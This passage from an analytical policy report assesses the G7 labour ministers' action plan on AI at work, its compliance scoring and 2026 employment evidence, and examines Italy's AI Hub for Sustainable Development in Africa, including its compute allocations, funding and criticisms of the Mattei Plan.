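In March 2025 the Labour 7 (2025) urged the G7 to follow up on the plan effectively. At an online meeting on 3 December, the G7 (2025) labour ministers launched the compendium of best practices that the leaders had promised at Kananaskis. The Labour 7 (2025) regretted that the ministers had negotiated no formal declaration or policy outcomes all year, and asked for measurable targets, for example on how many workers are covered by collective agreements.

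To prepare the compendium, the OECD and ILO sent governments a questionnaire and sorted the answers into the plan's six areas. The compendium is the closest thing to the progress report that the ministers ordered in Cagliari. But the two organisations had no baseline from 2024 and did not assess whether the measures work. They wrote that the compendium is not exhaustive and called for evaluations of the measures.

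Many of the measures are older than the 2024 plan and so are not progress on it, though they may well protect workers better than anything new. The British government listed its Equality Act of 2010, which bans discrimination in employment whether or not an employer uses AI. The EU's entries include a 1989 directive on workplace safety.

The plan's influence on Italy is less clear. Italy's AI law, Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025, covers many of the plan's areas and establishes a national observatory on AI at work, in which unions and employers take part. The plan did not prompt the law, because the Italian government had approved the bill in April 2024, before the G7 leaders ordered the plan. Italy also drafted guidelines on AI at work, whose recommendations include breaks to prevent "automation stress". The guidelines closely resemble the plan and may have drawn on it, though the G7 compendium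 does not say so.

A German project provides one of the few measured results. The labour ministry funded an AI system that helps the construction industry's accident insurer decide which sites to inspect. The share of visits that uncovered violations rose by 29% to 64%. A progress report needs results like this, but the compendium does not connect the project to the plan either.

The clearest case of a measure prompted by the plan was in France, where the labour minister announced a working group of government, employers, unions and researchers as a follow-up to the plan. By late 2025 the group had produced a series of webinars.

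The G7 labour ministers met in Geneva on 9 June 2026, although the Labour 7 had feared that France would drop the ministers' meetings that year. Building on the action plan, they agreed to set up a "G7 AI Training Hub", an online overview of public and private AI courses that the OECD will host (G7, 2026). The hub is unrelated to the AI Hub in Rome. It would make training easier to find and compare, but it covers only the first of the plan's six areas, the one that unions and employers disagree about least.

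### A score of 94%

Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, reached a much more favourable verdict on a related promise. They and their colleagues at the G7 Research Group assessed compliance between 15 June 2024 and 15 May 2025 with the leaders' commitment to work towards AI that "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". They scored this commitment, not the ministers' action plan.

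A member received +1 for at least four "strong actions", 0 for one to three strong actions or at least four weak ones, and −1 for less than that or for acting against the commitment. Attending a meeting counts as weak, while funding research or working with companies on AI opportunities counts as strong. Six countries and the EU received +1 and France received 0, which gives an average of 7/8, or 0.875. To convert this into a percentage, the group places −1 at 0% and +1 at 100%:

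(0.875 + 1) / 2 = 0.9375, or about 94%.

A member with one strong action scores 50%, and a fifth strong action adds nothing, so a score of 94% does not mean that members kept 94% of the promise. The score also does not measure whether AI made work more equal.

The analysts listed a very broad range of evidence, including a Japanese government video about fisheries that use AI to check tuna quality and an American subsidy for a semiconductor factory. Italy's list includes Prime Minister Meloni's meetings with Emirati leaders but omits the Cagliari meeting, which Italy hosted, although the lists for France and Japan record their attendance there. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2025), published in March, still gave Italy a 0. None of the 2025 actions on Italy's final list deals specifically with Italian workplaces.

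The scores for France and the United States were the most debatable. Rudolph and MacKellar gave France a 0 because it had not committed significant money or reformed its laws. Yet their examples of strong action include leading global summits on AI and work, and France had hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the future of work was one of the themes. The United States kept its +1 even though President Trump had repealed his predecessor's main executive order on AI and the scoring rules allow a −1 for cancelling relevant policies. They reasoned that the repeals did not directly undermine equal opportunities at work, and they gave weight to a new order on AI education and apprenticeships. That is defensible, but another analyst could have scored both countries differently under the same rules.

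### Jobs in 2026

In 2024 the ministers found only "limited evidence" that AI had reduced total employment, and this still holds. In its annual employment outlook, the OECD (2026) put unemployment across its member countries at 4.9% in May 2026 and the employment rate at a record 72.1% in the first quarter. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports that the ILO also expected global unemployment to remain stable at about 4.9% for the year.

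Surveys of companies have produced similar findings. The OECD repeated its survey on AI at work in 2026, surveying more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, published in December, reports that few firms said AI had played a major role in job cuts. *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), an article on the survey in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 39% of employers that use AI had increased their staff over the year and 11% had reduced it. These figures do not show that AI creates jobs, since companies that are growing anyway may be more likely to invest in it.

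*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected an increase of 0.5%.

Payroll records from Denmark are less reassuring. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, these firms had fallen behind their trend by 11% more than firms without AI had, because of reduced hiring, not layoffs. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. These firms employ too few people for the effect to show in national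 figures.

The Danish results are compatible with the surveys, because a manager can truthfully report that AI led to no job cuts while leaving vacancies unfilled. But the sources differ on firm size. Bonin and colleagues found the effect only in firms with fewer than the equivalent of 100 full-time employees, whereas the OECD survey suggests a larger risk for people who work for large employers. The Danish evidence can't resolve this difference because it comes from early adopters in one small country.

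A slowdown in hiring would hurt young people most. The OECD survey points to a larger risk for early-career and low-skilled workers. The OECD outlook is more cautious, noting that unemployment among young graduates has been rising relative to that of the working-age population since before the pandemic and that the role of language models so far "appears to be limited". According to an ILO report covered in HRD's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption*, 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in occupations highly exposed to AI. If a tenth of these jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young people would have to change jobs, become unemployed or leave the labour force. This figure illustrates scale and is not a forecast.

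The ministers designed much of their help for people who lose a job to AI. People whom companies don't hire because of AI get no redundancy pay and often have little claim to unemployment insurance. The plan's most relevant measures for them are apprenticeships and short courses for jobseekers. Governments that monitor AI's effect on the labour market, as the ministers suggested, would also need to track any fall in the number of vacancies that firms advertise.

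## Building the AI Hub for Africa

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development is the only one of Italy's three main products with an office, a budget and participants. The Toolkit and the action plan advise governments, while the Hub gives AI companies in African countries computing power, training and contacts. Its results should be easier to check because someone can count the companies and the hours of computing.

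### The shortage of data, compute and talent

*AI Hub for Sustainable Development*, a July 2024 report by the Italian G7 Presidency and UNDP on the Hub's design, describes how African developers often rely on AI models trained abroad on data that may not fit local conditions. Most language tools work best in languages such as English and French, and African institutions collect their data in formats that are hard to combine. Only 36 of the 54 African countries had rules on data protection and privacy.

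Africa is short of compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The report puts the penetration of cloud services in Africa at 15%. The rest of the continent would need about 700 new data centres and 1,000 megawatts of power to catch up with South Africa. The shortage is expensive for startups because AI companies spend roughly 80% of the capital they raise on computing.

Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for only 0.3% of global citations in AI journals. In a UNESCO survey of 32 African countries, 19 reported gaps in the resources and staff needed to teach AI. Many graduates struggle to find suitable jobs and leave. The figures come from different years and regions, and at least one is wrong. The report puts the number of African languages at about 200, but linguists count well over a thousand. Africa's shortage of AI resources is nonetheless clear. The World Economic Forum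 (2025) reported that the continent has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. An analyst quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* put its share of AI computing capacity at roughly 0.2%.

It is less clear how much of this gap Africa needs to close. The director general of the Bank of Italy argued in a speech, covered in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Angelini, con Piano Mattei accesso energia per 9 mln entro il 2030*, that Africa's immediate priority is to adopt existing AI effectively, without reproducing every layer of the technology. UNDP's *Africa’s AI Moment* puts more weight on local infrastructure, though it presents partnerships with foreign companies as the way to get it. The two views overlap in practice, because adapting an existing model to a local language still takes some compute, though far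 less than training one from scratch.

### From Verona to Rome

A month after Italy proposed the Hub in Verona, the diplomat Vincenzo Del Monaco led a delegation to Addis Ababa, where the African Union has its headquarters. The delegation spent two days meeting senior African Union officials, African ambassadors, the EU's envoy and companies (UNDP, 2024). The consultations eventually included more than 40 stakeholders across Africa.

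The July report, which UNDP (2024) presented as initial suggestions, came a few weeks after the G7 leaders welcomed the Hub. It proposed an advisory board of members from African politics, universities and civil society to guide the Hub towards African priorities. UNDP's *G7-Endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development Launches in Rome* (2025), which announced the opening a year later, names about twenty partners but does not mention such a board.

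In the autumn of 2024, Italy and UNDP tested two programmes, one for startups and one on bringing African languages into AI systems. According to UNDP's *Equitable AI for Africa* (2024), the startup pilot reached over 300 companies, and more than 30 language specialists joined the language programme. Opportunities for Youth (2024) advertised a trip to San Francisco from 12 to 14 November as the main reward for the selected startups, which would present their work at an event hosted by INNOVIT, an Italian innovation centre.

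That week, UNDP published a guest article by Tsado and Lee (2024), *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs*. Both writers know the field well, but they also had an interest in it. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai and Lee founded Zindi, which were both among the Hub's partners when it opened.

The Hub opened in Rome on 20 June 2025 before 500 guests from more than 60 countries, and UNDP announced 25 partnerships. Tonee Ndungu, chief executive of the Kenyan startup Kytabu, moderated the opening. His company had taken part in the 2024 pilot, and he had addressed the G7 ministers in Rome that October. By the opening, Kytabu had become a partner in the Hub's main programme for startups and in its report on green computing. The pilot helped Italy and UNDP find partners, but its effect on the other startups is harder to establish.

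### Leadership, money and partner countries

Italy's ministry of enterprises and UNDP lead the Hub jointly. UNDP runs the programmes and supplies the director. Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, was interim director when the Hub opened, and Keyzom Ngodup Massally was director by October 2026.

The Italian government approved €5 million a year for the Hub, according to Decode39's *New Italy's AI hub drives sustainable growth in Africa*. That is about €280,000 a year for each of the 18 partner countries in 2026. At the opening, the European Commission and Microsoft also signed agreements that UNDP said would "commit significant resources", but UNDP gave no amounts.

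These sums are too small for the goal that Adolfo Urso, the minister responsible, announced three days before the opening. UNDP's *The G7 endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development officially opens in Rome* (2025) quotes him promising support for "around 500,000 local startups over the next three years". Italy would contribute €15 million over that time, or €30 per startup. The figure of 500,000 is hard to believe and may have been a slip, since the July 2024 report counted 640 African technology startups that raised money in 2021.

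The Hub is part of the Mattei Plan, the Italian government's programme of investment and cooperation with African countries. The plan is named after Enrico Mattei, who founded the state oil company Eni and offered oil-producing countries better terms than its larger rivals did. Italy uses the plan to finance projects in the same six fields as the Hub, including agriculture and energy.

The plan also determines the Hub's partner countries. It began with four countries in North Africa (Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia) and five south of the Sahara (Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Côte d'Ivoire and the Republic of the Congo). Angola, Ghana, Mauritania, Senegal and Tanzania joined in 2025 (De Palo, 2026, *Nasce l'asse ferroviario Italia-Tanzania (grazie al Piano Mattei)*). The Italian Embassy in Nairobi lists 18 countries, adding the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Gabon, Rwanda and Zambia.

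Choosing countries this way is convenient for Italy, which already has projects and contacts there, but has little to do with AI. Nigeria and South Africa are still not partner countries, although the July 2024 report drew many of its examples of African AI from them. Nigerian startups could not apply for the Hub's first computing programme, however good their products, while much weaker startups from partner countries could.

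The Hub's components have also changed. In 2024 there were four: representative data, local talent, green computing and an "enabling environment", which included regulation and ethics. By 2026 the embassy listed data, green compute, talent, trust and financing. Trust seems to have replaced the enabling environment, and financing is new. AlgeriaTech gives nearly the same list (data, compute, skills, trust and capital) as the five conditions for the AI 10 Billion Initiative, the Hub's later and much larger investment plan.

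### The programmes from a participant's side

The Compute Accelerator is the main programme for startups. Its first round ran for six months from October 2025 and had two tracks, which the UN Innovation Network's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) calls "compute ready" and "compute curious". The first track had 20 places for companies with a tested product and an immediate need for processing power. The second had 100 places for companies at an earlier stage. Entrepreneurs, startups and research teams from the 14 countries that were partners at the time could apply, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens for African AI Innovators*.

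According to Egypt Innovate's *AI Startups* (2025), applications for the "compute ready" track closed in August, and interviews followed in the first half of September. The programme offered successful companies cloud credits, access to processors, technical mentoring, training on data, help with hiring, and introductions to technology firms from Italy and other G7 countries. The call for applications mentions no fee or share of the company in return, and refers only vaguely to "mentorship and reinvestment" as a way of building up the local industry.

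The AI Infrastructure Builder is for companies that supply what other AI companies need, such as data centres, cloud services, energy and payment systems. The UN Innovation Network's *AI Infrastructure Builders Application* (2025) describes three phases, from setting up cloud infrastructure to running platforms for training and using AI models. Participants get contacts in government and help with business plans and finding seed capital, though the Hub does not promise to provide the capital itself. Africa Solutions Media Hub reported that ten companies take part, including Horus Labs, which is building data centres for AI.

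Cyber4Africa, launched in May 2026, offers AI startups security assessments, training and expert advice, partly online and partly at a Cisco site in Nairobi. It could help small companies that handle health or payment data but cannot afford a security team.

Crane AI Labs, a language-technology company, operates in Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates, according to Deep Learning Indaba's *Accepted African Startups*. Through the Hub, it ran a model on Luganda, a major language of Uganda, using the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. Cineca, a consortium of Italian universities and public bodies, runs Leonardo. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) calls Crane the first African language-technology company to run a model on a European supercomputer.

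In June 2026 Crane signed an agreement with IRIS Africa to develop voice technology and tools for local languages. Twist, a company owned by an Italian investment fund, expressed interest in supplying refurbished phones, tablets and laptops that could run Crane's voice AI offline. The combination makes sense because many potential users lack both a reliable connection and a good phone. But the embassy reported no sales, users or test results for Crane, so it is too early to say whether the supercomputer time led to a product that people use.

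### The results to scale

The Hub's best-known figure is 1.5 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals

1,500,000 / 8,760 ≈ 171 processors running for a year.

The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026) describes the hours as an "allocation" to 130 innovators, made up of the 120 companies in the Compute Accelerator and the ten infrastructure builders. According to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution*, Del Monaco, by then Italy's ambassador, spoke of hours "already distributed". The embassy's website lists them as "deployed". None of these three accounts gives the number of hours used, which may be lower than the number received.

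Divided equally, the allocation gives each participant about 11,500 hours, enough to run a server with eight processors for 60 days. A startup could use that to adapt an existing model to a new language or train a small model, but not to train a large language model. Data Phoenix describes an EU competition in which each winner received 2 million GPU hours on Leonardo or a similar machine to train a single large model, more than the Hub's 130 participants received together.

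Egypt Innovate cites a comparison much more favorable to the Hub, from a market analysis by the Hub's own Africa Green Compute Coalition. In that analysis, African demand is over 7 million GPU hours in three years, and the Hub's allocation would cover about a fifth of it. But 7 million hours would keep only about 270 GPUs busy for three years, which is very little for a continent. The estimate probably reflects what African companies expect to buy at current prices, and they would use more if computing were cheaper.

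The embassy also lists "USD 3M+ Compute Cells" among the Hub's results, without explaining the term. Dividing $3 million by 1.5 million hours gives $2 an hour, a plausible commercial price for renting an AI processor. The figure is therefore most likely the market value of the same hours, and adding the two would count the same help twice. The $3 million comes to about $23,000 per participant. Google's accelerator for African startups has only 15 companies but offers each up to $350,000 in cloud credits, according to iAfrica.

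Most of this help relies on hardware that Africans do not own. Leonardo is in Italy, and the other two suppliers, Amazon and Microsoft, rent out their own machines. Hung (2026) examined 46 AI infrastructure projects announced in Africa between 2019 and 2025, worth $12.7 billion, and found that global data-centre operators, large technology firms and development banks dominate them. Free credits from such firms are useful, but a startup that builds its product on one company's cloud may find it costly to leave when the credits run out. Britain and Canada's £58 million AI for Development programme takes a different approach and includes a cluster of processors at an African university (University of Cape Town, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026).

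Some of the 25 partnerships announced in Rome led to services. Cineca and Amazon joined the Compute Accelerator at the opening and then supplied computing, as did Microsoft. There is no comparable evidence for most of the other partnerships, and the embassy counts the partnerships themselves as one of the results.

The agreements signed in Bologna in June 2026 are easier to assess, because the embassy described each of them. It announced seven partnerships between African innovators and "European industry leaders":

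| African or regional partner | Other party | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLeaf | Fondazione Edmund Mach, an Italian research institute | Scientific testing of AI that detects crop diseases |
| Africa Compute Fund | IRIS Africa | Access to computing |
| Chestify AI Labs | IRIS Africa | Wider use of AI for chest X-rays |
| Crane AI Labs | IRIS Africa | Local languages and voice technology |
| Crane AI Labs | Twist | Refurbished devices |
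| Africa Compute Fund | Twist | Refurbished devices |
| Apodissi/Afrigene | Armstrong EdTech | Multilingual teaching with AI |

The embassy gave no price, deadline or quantity for any of these, and described Twist's part as an expression of interest. The DeepLeaf agreement may be the most valuable, because an independent institute will test whether the company's models work, which farmers and investors need to know before they pay for them. Chestify's software had already screened nearly 50,000 patients, but the embassy did not say how many of those screenings depended on the Hub. Aise's *IA Europa-Africa* adds that Bologna's university helped to organise the meeting and that its professors spoke on supercomputing and regulation.

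### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

UNDP and the African Development Bank, which lends to African governments and companies, launched the far larger AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi on 9 and 10 February 2026. The initiative is meant to attract up to $10 billion for AI in Africa by 2035. The embassy described the event more modestly, as a "co-design launch" to start work on the plan.

Forecasts of the initiative's effect on employment have varied. The embassy forecast up to 45 million jobs, and the bank forecast 40 million in eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*. By October, UNDP (2026) wrote that the initiative could "contribute to 25 million jobs". Even for 25 million jobs, $10 billion is only $400 per job, far too little to create one directly. The forecast makes sense only if AI makes the wider economy much more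 productive, and then most of the credit would belong to other investors and to the companies that adopt AI.

After Nairobi, the Hub brought African and European companies together in Turin on 12 March and in Bologna in June. In September it joined the bank, Google and Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, in offering African officials free AI training, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026).

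From 5 to 7 October, Massally led a UNDP delegation to the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move the initiative "from launch to delivery". In each country, the two organisations plan to identify where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together to fund them. They will start with five countries and want to reach twenty by the end of 2027. The target is now $1 billion a year for a decade. UNDP's account of the mission names no investor and no pledged sum, and ends by inviting governments, banks and philanthropies to join.

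The amounts connected with the Hub therefore differ greatly in how firm they are:

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Italian funding for the Hub | €5 million a year | Approved by the government |
| Computing for participants | Probably worth over $3 million | Allocated |
| EU and Microsoft agreements | Not stated at the opening | Pledged |
| Mattei Plan as a whole | €5 billion, of which nearly €1.2 billion approved by mid-2026 | Partly approved |
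| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion | Target |

None of these figures records spending, and approved projects can take years to pay out. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Piano Mattei per l’Africa, mobilitati quasi 1,2 miliardi di euro* (2026) describes the Mattei Plan's €1.2 billion as "mobilised", while De Palo (2026), in *Energia, acqua e agricoltura*, describes it as approved.

### Criticisms of the Mattei Plan

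The best-known complaint about the Mattei Plan is that Italy wrote it without asking Africans. When Prime Minister Meloni presented it at the Rome summit in January 2024, Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, said that African countries would have liked to be consulted. *L’Africa detta le priorità, l’Italia investe* (De Palo, 2026) reports that Edmondo Cirielli, the deputy foreign minister, gave Italy's current answer in parliament in October, saying that the West used to impose its choices but Africa now sets the priorities.

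The Hub has a better record on this than the plan did at first, because the talks in Addis Ababa took place before the leaders endorsed it. Opp's claim that African priorities were shaping "every aspect" of its programmes is still an exaggeration. Italy had already decided that the Hub would be in Rome and led by an Italian ministry, and the partner countries came from an Italian list. African participants could influence what the programmes offer, but the advisory board would have given them a more regular say over the Hub as a whole.

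Critics also suspect that the plan mainly serves Italian companies. They have some grounds, because the ministry in charge exists to promote Italian business, and the Hub's partners include the Italian AI firms Almawave and Domyn and the employers' federation Confindustria. Italian officials do not deny the commercial interest. Urso wants the Hub to rely on "market-driven projects". A foreign ministry official argued in LaPresse's *Piano Mattei, Gatti (MAECI): "Crescita Africa è anche crescita Italia"* (2026) that Africa's growth is also Italy's. That can be true, and a company with something to gain may stay longer than a donor. The claim would be easier to believe if Italy published how much of the Hub's money goes to Italian suppliers and how much to African companies.

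A third criticism is that much of the plan's money is not new, because Italy drew most of the initial funding from its existing climate fund and development budget. This criticism applies less to the Hub. Its €5 million a year comes from reserve funds in the state budget, which normally pay for new measures, so it probably did not replace an existing aid project. It is harder to tell whether the computing credits are new support, because Amazon and Microsoft already gave credits to startups elsewhere and might have given some of these anyway.

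The African partners who have spoken publicly are mostly favourable. Karim Beguir, founder of the AI company InstaDeep, told the G7 ministers in 2024 that "win–win partnerships" with richer countries were possible. According to The Standard, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, named computing infrastructure, "sovereign talent and shared innovation" as the basis of the coming economy. The Hub has so far fallen short of the sovereignty Thigo emphasised, since its participants mostly use machines that belong to others. The Hub's infrastructure builders are the most likely to change that, but they still have to find their own capital.
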